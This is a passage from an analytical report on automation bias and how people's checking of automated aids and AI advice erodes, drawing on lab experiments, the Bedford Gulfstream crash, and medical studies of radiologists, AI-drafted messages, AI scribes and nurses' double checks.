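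But the objection is about how often people look, so it cannot explain why 11 students looked at everything necessary and still missed the fault. The Berlin benchmark is also weak because it sets a standard of completeness, listing the readings that would settle a diagnosis. Whether opening all of them every time is worth the effort depends on how serious an error would be, which the experiment did not specify. A student who opened 92% of the readings might have been behaving optimally.

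In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is an everyday notion that researchers have treated as a scientific one. They said researchers explain it by substituting other labels, such as overconfidence, without breaking it down into anything more specific. No evidence could refute such an explanation, because an operator's complacency is used to explain why he missed an alarm, while the missed alarm is taken as proof that he was complacent.

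Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent what went wrong and so lead to ineffective remedies. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, mainly defending three related concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had attacked: trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and self-reports, that each is distinct from how well the person performs, and that claims about them can be shown to be false.

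Complacency can explain an error without circularity only if researchers measure checking separately from the error. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports such a measurement, using logs from a space-capsule simulation. During the first nine faults, when the diagnostic aid was right, students who later accepted a wrong diagnosis opened 49% of the relevant readings, while those who later rejected it opened 89%. Incomplete checking therefore came before the error and predicted it.

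In the 2012 experiment, the same kind of measure did not predict the error, because students who missed the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who caught it. Complacency, in the sense of incomplete checking, therefore explains some misses but not others. "Looking-but-not-seeing" has some independent support as an explanation for the rest, from the time people spent on each reading and their answers afterwards, although both come from small groups. Without that support, it would only be a name for those cases and would be open to Dekker and Hollnagel's charge.

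Someone investigating a missed error at work can apply the same standard. Calling the clerk complacent adds nothing to the fact that she missed the error, but the investigator can check the access log to see whether she stopped opening delivery notes in June, two weeks after she took over the complaints.

### What brings checking back

Warning people that an automated aid can fail does not do much by itself. Bahner and colleagues warned all 24 students in their study that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half of the students also experienced two failures, in which the aid raised no alarm for a real fault. The researchers gave feedback after each training unit so that everyone in this group knew what they had missed. They later excluded one student for not following instructions.

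In the test that followed, the aid correctly handled nine faults and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The trained students had also been checking more while the aid reported nothing wrong, making about 19 requests for information a minute against 14. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the two groups did almost equally well, with 22% and 18% failing to notice. By then, the students who had only been warned had also experienced a failure. Training had mainly helped students avoid the first miss, which matters a great deal if that miss is the one that does the most harm.

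The training had a narrow effect, however. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, about three quarters of the students accepted it, and those trained on missed alarms did no better than the others. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. People seem to learn which function of a system fails and check only that function more. A clerk who has seen the AI misread tax rates may start checking tax rates and still pay for the same delivery twice when the AI fails to flag the duplicate.

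Seeing an aid give one wrong diagnosis can be enough to make people less likely to accept another. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of these 44 students, 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. With only eleven errors, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The two errors in the first group are too few to show whether an early failure stops people from skipping readings, from looking at them inattentively, or both.

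The early failure affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. Among the students who worked for all four half-hour blocks, those who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the difference lasted to the end. Trust among those who had seen the failure slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses.

Wolfe's group found a remedy for the prevalence effect that also relies on experience. Several attempts to make people more willing to report rare targets failed, but brief practice periods helped if targets were common in them and people got feedback on each answer. People then kept up their detection through periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

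It is unknown how long these effects last at work. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months and years, but a laboratory study has to compress that time into a few hours. Their longest sessions had about two hours of work and 20 correct diagnoses between the early failure and the final one, compared with six months and 11,300 invoices for the clerk.

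## Skipped checks in aviation

An aircraft's recorder can hold data from months of routine flights, so after an accident investigators can sometimes count how often the crew had performed a particular check. They had this data for a business jet that crashed in Bedford, Massachusetts, on 31 May 2014, after its crew tried to take off with the flight controls locked.

The trust that mattered in this accident was between two pilots who nearly always flew together and shared a routine that had always worked. Although AI played no part, the case shows how a team can stop doing a check for most of a year when the work goes well and nobody outside the team is looking.

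### The takeoff at Bedford

A gust lock protects a parked Gulfstream G-IV from wind damage by holding still its elevators, ailerons and rudder, the moving surfaces that steer the aircraft. A pilot should release the lock with a red handle before starting the engines. Once the engines are running, the flight manual requires a flight-control check, in which a pilot moves each control as far as it will go in both directions. The controls will not move if the lock is still on, so even a hasty check reveals the mistake.

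The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) reconstructs the accident from the aircraft's recorders. In the 11 minutes between boarding and reaching the runway, the pilots said little to each other and did not mention a checklist. They did not release the lock or check the controls. As the jet turned onto the runway, they received a message that the rudder had reached a limit. They discussed it briefly and carried on, which the manual allowed.

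The pilot flying pushed the throttles forward, but they stopped at about half their usual travel. He switched on the autothrottle, which moved them a little further, and said he couldn't get any more by hand. His colleague did not reply, and a few seconds later began calling out the speeds as usual. At about 129 knots, the pilot flying could not pull back the control column. He said "lock is on" seven times in 13 seconds, and his colleague again did not answer.

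The pilots could still have stopped on the pavement if they had braked and cut the power within about 11 seconds of the first "lock is on". Instead, one of them shut off hydraulic pressure to the controls, a trick that some G-IV pilots used to free a stuck lock on the ground. It works at taxiing speed but probably not at 150 knots. They began braking after 10 seconds but left the power on for another four seconds. The jet ran off the end of the runway into a ravine and caught fire, and all seven people on board died.

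### Why the interlock did not stop them

Gulfstream told the investigators that the G-IV had three protections against a takeoff with locked controls. The crew would discover the problem during the flight-control check, an interlock would limit the throttles, and a pilot would notice the red handle next to the flap lever. The first protection worked only if someone did the check and the third only if a pilot noticed the handle at night, so only the interlock could have worked without diligence from the crew.

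Gulfstream designed the interlock to stop the throttles at 6°, which gives too little power for the aircraft to accelerate much. When investigators tried nine G-IVs in service, the throttles moved to between 18° and 24° with the lock on. At Bedford, a pin in the lock handle probably also broke and let the throttles move further. But the NTSB calculated that the jet would have reached takeoff speed even if the throttles had stayed where the interlock first stopped them. It would have taken about 7 seconds longer and used another 1,200 feet of runway.

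Nobody had tested the interlock on a G-IV before the aircraft entered service. Gulfstream had adapted it from earlier models, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepted a review of three engineering drawings as proof that it met the rules. Anyone weighing the risk of a skipped control check would reasonably, but wrongly, have counted on the interlock as a backup. An automatic safeguard justifies relaxing a human check only if someone has tested the safeguard with the error present.

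The NTSB named three probable causes: the crew's failure to check the flight controls, their attempt to take off with the controls locked, and their delay in stopping. It also blamed the crew's habit of ignoring checklists, Gulfstream's failure to make the interlock work, and the FAA's failure to notice that it didn't work.

### How the check disappeared

The recorder held data from 175 takeoffs in the nine months before the accident, all by the same two pilots. They did a complete flight-control check before two of them, moved one or two of the three sets of surfaces through their full range before another 16, and did not fully check any set before the remaining 157. The NTSB's often-quoted figure of 98% is the share of takeoffs without a complete check. But a partial check would have been enough to catch this error, because the gust lock holds all three sets of surfaces. The crew's catch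 rate for a locked aircraft was therefore about 10%.

The pilots knew what they were supposed to do. Both had passed a training course with simulator sessions in September 2013, soon after the recording begins, so nearly all the skipped checks came after the training. A contract pilot who had flown with the younger pilot two or three times several years earlier said the younger pilot did a complete control check before each flight, though without formally working through the checklist. The younger pilot may have been more careful with a stranger beside him, or he may have grown less careful over the years.

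According to the accident report, the two pilots had both worked for the same owners for at least 12 years and had flown the G-IV for about seven. Together they crewed 84.5% of the aircraft's flying hours in 2013 and all of them in 2014. *Gulfstream crew attempted fatal takeoff with controls locked* (Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, 2015) states that they had flown together for 12 years, which is a stronger claim than the report supports.

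The NTSB attributed the crew's handling of checklists to complacency that had developed because the two pilots flew almost exclusively with each other. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection that such explanations are circular applies only in part, because the recorder documented the skipped checks independently of the accident. But the NTSB acknowledged that it had little evidence about why the crew stopped checking, since both pilots were dead and had no recent colleagues to ask. It suggested that crews who perform a check for years without finding a problem come to see it as unimportant and turn their efforts elsewhere. The NTSB thought procedural drift had probably played a part.

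The company had little chance of noticing. Its chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that crews followed procedures, was one of the two pilots. The company had no programme for reviewing flight data. It had passed two voluntary safety audits, and the second auditor wrote that "best practices are consistently employed in all facets of the program", although no flights took place during the audit for him to observe. The NTSB doubted that watching a flight would have revealed the full extent of the problem. Pilots who check the controls in a simulator with an examiner present would probably also do so with an auditor in the cabin.

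### How common skipped checks are

The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association to find out how often other business crews skipped the control check. The resulting study, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (September 2016), used recorded data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015.

| | Complete check | Partial check | No check |
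|---|---|---|---|
| Bedford crew, 175 earlier takeoffs | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Flights in the NBAA study | 82% | 16% | 2% |

The Bedford crew were extreme compared with the crews in this study, although the NTSB had suggested that they might not be unusual. But the study drew its data from flight-data monitoring programmes, which only about 1% of business operators had at the time. Operators who choose to have their flights reviewed are probably more careful than those who don't, so the rate of skipped checks in the whole industry may well have been higher.

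In *Bad Habits*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Werfelman (2016) reported the result under a line saying that nearly a fifth of business pilots habitually neglected the check. But the data are counts of flights, so they cannot establish a habit. A noncompliance rate of 17.66% could mean that every crew cut the check short on about one flight in six, or that about one crew in six always did. A better checklist might help in the first case, but in the second someone would have to find the crews concerned.

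News of the accident had a limited effect. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80% before the accident and 1.47% afterwards, but some of that fall may have come earlier, since the highest monthly rate (6.29%) was in January 2013. Partial checks did not become significantly less common. In the three months after the NTSB published its final report, 17.58% of flights still lacked a complete check, almost exactly the earlier average. The fatal accident and its widely publicised explanation changed these crews' behaviour about as much as the verbal warnings changed the behaviour of the students in Berlin.

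Airline crews skip steps too. The NTSB cites observers' records of more than 20,000 flights, and crews intentionally departed from procedure at least once on 49% of them. Most such departures are far less serious than leaving out a control check, so the 49% is not comparable to the 17.66%.

For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), Key Dismukes and Ben Berman observed 60 airline flights from the cockpit. They recorded 899 deviations from procedure, about 15 per flight, including 194 in checklist use and 391 in monitoring. Pilots skipped items, worked from memory, or gave the correct response to an item without looking at the switch or gauge it referred to. They also made required callouts late or not at all. A colleague can hear that a callout is missing but can't tell from a correct response whether the pilot looked.

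Pilots sometimes skip checks for reasons other than long familiarity. The NTSB's *Flight Control Locks* (2015), a safety alert, lists four accidents within two years in which pilots tried to fly with a control lock in place. One pilot, in a small Cessna, said he had gone through the checklist but had not moved the controls because he was afraid of knocking his tablet off its mount on the control yoke. The check had become slightly inconvenient, and he had no reason to expect a problem.

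### Over-reliance on automation

The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 shows how people can fail to watch a machine, whereas Bedford shows how they stop checking their own work. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), three of the 291 passengers died when the Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway.

Asiana flight 214 approached San Francisco too high. According to ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana flight 214 in San Francisco*, the captain selected an unsuitable autopilot mode and took other actions that, without his realising it, stopped the autothrottle from controlling airspeed. Nobody noticed as the aircraft lost speed and sank below the correct path. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that the thrust levers were at idle, another sign that the approach was going wrong. The crew didn't try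 to climb away until they were below 100 feet.

Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that the crew of Asiana Flight 214 "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted". The NTSB listed inadequate monitoring of airspeed among the probable causes. Among the contributing factors, it listed the complexity of the automatic systems and Boeing's inadequate description of them. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that Boeing disputed one of the conclusions, saying that the 777's automatic flight system had flown more than 200 million hours on several models.

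That record gives little information about the moments when the autothrottle is no longer holding the speed, just as the clerk's ordinary invoices gave little information about foreign credit notes. At San Francisco, anyone who looked could have seen the correct airspeed, so closer monitoring could have made up for the misunderstanding. A second pilot does not guarantee that someone will look, and experiments on whether two-person crews reduce automation bias have had discouraging results.

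Since 2019, US airline rules have required the pilot who is not flying to carry out assigned monitoring duties. A 2017 FAA circular advises airlines to define those duties clearly and make sure crews understand the reason for each procedure. That advice is relevant to the Bedford crew, who had probably never seen the control check reveal a problem. But their jet flew under the lighter rules for private operations, so the airline requirement would not have covered it.

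EASA, the European regulator, has started to extend its guidance to AI. A 2024 concept paper distinguishes systems that assist a person (level 1) from those that work with one as a team (level 2), and covers what explanations each should give its user. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on proposed standards for trustworthy AI in aviation. Such standards mainly address what a manufacturer must demonstrate before a system enters service. It is up to the operator to monitor whether crews still check the system two years later.

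### Whether it helps to know your colleague

The NTSB's account of Bedford seems to support rotating crews. Pilots at a large airline constantly work with people they have just met, so they need to follow standard procedures, and two pilots rarely fly together long enough to tacitly agree to skip a check. In a company with only two pilots, both can gradually start skipping the same checks.

Older evidence suggests that crews are more dangerous when the pilots are new to flying together. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators cited the crew's actions. Eleven of the 15 accidents with the relevant information happened on the first day the captain and first officer flew together. Seven happened on the pair's first flight together, out of 16 for which this was known. In 31 of the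 37 accidents, a pilot failed to notice or challenge a colleague's mistake.

The strength of this evidence about familiarity depends on how often crews are new to each other on flights that end safely. If pairs stay together for three days and make four flights a day, a third of accidents would fall on the first day by chance and one in twelve on the first flight, far below the observed 73% and 44%. If pairs change every day, all accidents happen on a first day, and a quarter would fall on the first flight by chance. The samples are also small, and more than half of the first officers in the 37 accidents were in their first year in that position, so inexperience may explain some of the apparent effect of unfamiliarity.

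A simulator study offers firmer evidence that familiarity helps crews. Clayton Foushee and colleagues at NASA reported in 1986 that tired crews who had just finished several days of flying together made fewer serious errors than rested crews who had not. The benefit of having recently worked together apparently outweighed the effects of fatigue.

These findings are compatible with the Bedford accident if the effects of familiarity depend on the task and on how long the pilots have flown together. After a few days together, two pilots know how the other works and find it easier to coordinate and to speak up when something unexpected happens. After years together, they may also have stopped doing routine steps that never seem to matter. The accident and simulator studies compare only the first day or flight with the next few, so they include no pairs who had flown together for years, as the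 Bedford pilots had. If this explanation is right, a pair's coordination errors should fall quickly as they fly together, while the number of checks they skip should rise slowly.

Nobody has shown that pattern directly, and Bedford fits it imperfectly, since years together did not help those two pilots communicate when the controls would not move. Researchers could test it with flight data if they sorted skipped checks by how many flights each pair had already made together, but the NBAA study published its results only by month. Permanent pairs may be the more relevant comparison for human-AI teams, because a person who uses the same AI system every day gets no new colleague to notice which steps are being skipped.

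### What the operator could have seen

The Bedford jet stored its flight data on a removable memory card. A control check shows up clearly in the data because the elevators, ailerons and rudder each move from one stop to the other between engine start and takeoff. A simple program can count the flights on which they don't. The NTSB did this for the accident aircraft and noted how easy it was.

An operator would not have needed many flights to notice the Bedford crew's pattern of incomplete checks. If a crew falls short of a complete check on 17.66% of flights, the average in the NBAA study, and each flight is independent, the probability of five incomplete checks in a row is about one in 5,800. The Bedford crew completed only two checks in 175 takeoffs, so they must have had such a run by their fifteenth recorded takeoff. Because they averaged about 19 takeoffs a month, a reviewer could have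 raised the matter roughly eight months before the accident.

The partial checks were a second warning. In the most recent one, 12 flights before the accident, the crew moved the elevators and ailerons fully but not the rudder. A reviewer who saw complete, partial and missing checks from the same two pilots would have had good reason to ask what they thought the procedure was. Since the chief pilot was one of them, someone else, such as the owner or an outside analyst, would have had to review the data.

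A review of the earlier takeoffs alone would have found nothing wrong. The elevators began to move at the normal speed on every one, and the throttles went smoothly to their usual setting on each of the last 20.

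## Checks on AI advice and medication in medicine

A flight recorder stores every movement of the rudder, so investigators could count the checks that the Bedford pilots skipped. Hospitals have no comparable record of whether a doctor examined a scan properly before agreeing with an AI. Most of the medical evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers give doctors wrong advice and count how many follow it. Researchers have also watched nurses on the wards carry out a much older verification step, in which a second nurse checks a dose before the patient receives it.

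### Wrong suggestions about scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard code for breast images that helps determine the next step in a patient's care. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

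| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, gave a mammogram the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

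The radiologists never read the same mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also reports. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify anyway, so the wrong advice may not account for the whole drop. A radiologist who rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong category also counted as incorrect, so 19.8% may understate how often radiologists rejected wrong suggestions.

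Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use. Frequent errors should make people more suspicious, so radiologists might catch an even smaller share of rare errors. But nobody's treatment depended on these readings, and radiologists may take more care with real patients.

Two smaller studies did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Experience seems to have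 protected readers completely in this study, but only partly in the mammogram study. The aneurysm study had only about three readers at each level of experience, too few to establish that experts are safe from the AI's errors.

The other study concerned cancers that the AI failed to flag. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. According to Sánchez, they found a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports eye-tracking data showing that they looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. These readers apparently paid less attention to the right area, whereas many students in the Berlin experiment had opened the right reading but failed to take it in. The study was small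 and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

This may not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI breaking down. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its suggestions to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last. The mammogram study, by contrast, scattered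 wrong suggestions among right ones. In the last ten cases, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's suggestion before they listened. The other half had to classify the sound and rate their confidence before seeing the suggestion, and could then revise their answer. The researchers expected this second procedure, a form of cognitive forcing, to help people reject wrong advice.

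Average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Unaided accuracy, measured from the first answers of the answer-first group, did not decline significantly over the session.

The last block gives an unusually clean measure of checking. The AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they contradicted it. They caught its errors 58.33% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

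Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion did not bring the expected benefit. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the suggestion first. Results varied widely within both groups of 24, and the gap of 12.5 percentage points is only about 1.7 standard errors, which is not enough to conclude that answering first does harm. Whenever participants who had answered first changed an answer to match the AI in that block, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

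Only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, which is about neutral, although the AI had just been wrong ten times in a row. Confidence fell sooner than trust. In the answer-first group, people became less sure of their unaided answers even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

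Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although experience did not affect the results. The AI also failed faster and more completely than a real one probably would. A slower decline would be harder to notice, but doctors on a ward would have other information about the patient.

The participants had evidence of the AI's decline, but it was hard to see from one case to the next. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. She would disagree with the AI on about 2.6 of the first ten cases, 4.4 of the next ten, 5 of the third ten and 8 of the last. She could not tell from any single disagreement who was wrong, but she could notice the decline by counting her disagreements. To do that, she would have to record her own answer before seeing the AI's, which may be a better reason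 for answering first than any immediate gain in accuracy.

Someone also has to track an AI system's errors across many patients. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor treating patients under time pressure. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, supports their point. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors and nurses who received the alerts saw one patient at a time, and nobody had recognised how poorly the model performed.

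### Reviewing written drafts

An AI-drafted letter to a patient can be wrong in any sentence or leave something out. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and many sent the faulty drafts unedited.

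Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They could choose whether to consult a language model on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the group given unaltered advice. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

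Real drafts contain fewer errors than the drafts in these experiments. *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Patient Messaging Systems*, a Mass General Brigham study of replies by GPT-4, a model from 2023, reports that 58% were acceptable without edits and 7% would have been unsafe if sent unedited. At that rate, a doctor who answers 20 messages a day would see one or two unsafe drafts daily. With a better model she might see one a month, and would have much less reason to expect it.

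When doctors edit AI drafts, they are not necessarily looking for errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly and changed others by giving the AI instructions. Much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and their patients' expectations. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly but introduced errors, perhaps because each instruction produced new text that needed checking.

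The amount of editing is a poor measure of checking. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI "scribe" that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical note. At an Australian hospital service, 100 clinicians used it for 7,499 consultations. The abstract says clinicians accepted 58% of outputs without modification, but this figure measures how much text 21 drafts had in common with the final notes. A clinician who reads a good draft carefully and one who doesn't read it at all would both leave the wording unchanged.

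Of the 43 clinicians who answered the survey, 47% had seen the scribe invent information, including drug allergies, medications and blood pressure readings. One doctor said that "busy doctors don't check things" and worried that people would stop checking once they got used to the scribe. Another could not remember whether something in a note had happened during the consultation, and so trusted the draft. A clinician can check a note only against the recording or her own memory. If she leaves twenty notes until the evening, she may not remember the consultations well enough to notice an invented detail.

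*Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, included 141 who used AI scribes. Of these, 44% found errors in 10–30% of their notes. While 41% corrected nearly all their notes, 16% corrected no more than one in ten. Such infrequent correction could mean either better notes or less checking.

Human review can work well when errors are common. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. With so many errors in the drafts, reviewers had good reason to distrust them.

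*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* comes closer to the case of a good AI with rare errors. It found six omissions and one invented entry in 50 AI-drafted discharge notes. The invented entry recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. The six omissions were probably minor, because physicians writing by hand left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes. Omissions are generally harder to catch than inventions, though, because the reader has to think of something that is not on the page.

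Careful review also takes time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a primary care trial covering 10,679 replies, in which doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. The extra reading suggests that these doctors were still checking.

### Medication alerts and the second nurse

Prescribing software was warning doctors about dangerous doses and drug combinations long before language models existed. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera had 120 medical students prescribe for fictional patients in a simulated system. In some scenarios the software gave correct alerts, in others it raised false alarms or missed a real error, and in the rest the students had no software. They could always look up drugs in a reference.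 Fewer of them opened the relevant entry when the software was wrong than when they worked without it, and those who did not open it missed more bad prescriptions and acted on more false alarms. The students had evidently treated the software as a replacement for looking the drug up.

Some medication checks involve no software. For many drugs, hospital policy requires a second nurse to verify the dose before the first one gives it. *Systemic Causes of In-Hospital Intravenous Medication Errors* describes a mistake in which a doctor orders 1 mg of a drug that comes at 10 mg per millilitre, and a nurse draws up 1 ml, ten times the dose. In a primed double check, she holds up the syringe and says "one for bed four". Her colleague sees a 1 on the order and a 1 on the syringe, and signs. In an independent double check, the colleague reads the order and the vial without this cue, works out that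 the dose is 0.1 ml, and only then looks at the syringe.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, then compared what the nurses had given with the medical records. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 3,296 of these (92.5%), an independent check for 36 (1.0%), and an incomplete check or none for the other 231.

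Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses did the required double checks more than 90% of the time, but that these checks made no significant difference to the number of errors or their potential severity. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit remains possible. The interval is wide partly because nurses rarely skipped the check, which left few unchecked doses for comparison.

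Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes. At that rate, the 3,296 primed checks took about 350 hours.

The policy did not require a double check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower when they did, and the errors were less serious. A nurse who asks for an optional check may have a specific doubt that her colleague can address, but she may also be more careful in general. The confidence intervals for required and optional checks overlap a good deal, so it is uncertain whether optional checks work better.

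Thirty-six independent checks are far too few to test whether such checks would have prevented the errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* is more favourable to double-checking in general, reporting a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers are better than one, partly because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, nevertheless recommends independent checks, reasoning that two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. That holds for misread labels and faulty arithmetic, but not for a mistake in the doctor's order, which both nurses rely on.

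Nurses may also have done more checks than usual because observers were watching. In a simulation exercise with opioids, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. The most common was checking the dose, which fewer than half did.

Familiarity seems to matter here as it did at Bedford. The review of intravenous errors lists checking less thoroughly with a trusted colleague among the causes. A doctor who reads an AI's suggestion before looking at the scan is in much the same position as the second nurse who hears "one for bed four". The heart-sound experiment also shows that an independent first opinion is of little use if the person drops it as soon as the AI disagrees. The second nurse needs to work out 0.1 ml for herself and insist on it, even when a colleague she respects is holding a full syringe.

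### Better averages with a weaker check

A hospital manager could reply that patients care about the final result. If doctors find more disease with AI than without, it may not matter that they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

The best evidence for this reply comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez's summary, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that screening missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so detection rose without an increase in interval cancers. This is much stronger evidence about normal screening than a reader experiment with planted errors.

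The gain in MASAI and the losses in the reader experiments can both be real, because a good AI misses only a small share of all cancers. Suppose, using figures from the eye-tracking study, that readers without AI find 71% of all cancers, while readers with AI confirm 95% of the cancers it flags and find 39% of those it misses. If the AI flags 90 of every 100 cancers, readers with AI find about 85 of those and 4 of the other 10, for a total of 89. Without AI, they would find 71 in total, including 7 of the 10 that the AI missed.

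The result depends on the AI continuing to work. If the AI handles images from a new scanner badly and flags only 50 of every 100 cancers, the same readers find 67, fewer than they would without it. With these figures, AI support does more harm than good once the AI flags fewer than 57% of cancers. In the heart-sound experiment, participants likewise did worse with the AI from the second block on than people did without it, and most of them did not notice that the AI had changed.

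Average results for a working AI are weak evidence of what happens when it fails. A trial like MASAI can justify using the AI, but the radiologists in the trial did not face a malfunction on the scale that Schlicker and colleagues simulated.

A more accurate AI also does not always raise doctors' average performance. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not measure why they scored lower than GPT-4 alone. The benefit was clear in colonoscopy, where the AI marks a spot on the screen and the doctor can inspect it at once. In one trial, doctors detected adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they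 used AI and 40.4% when they did not.

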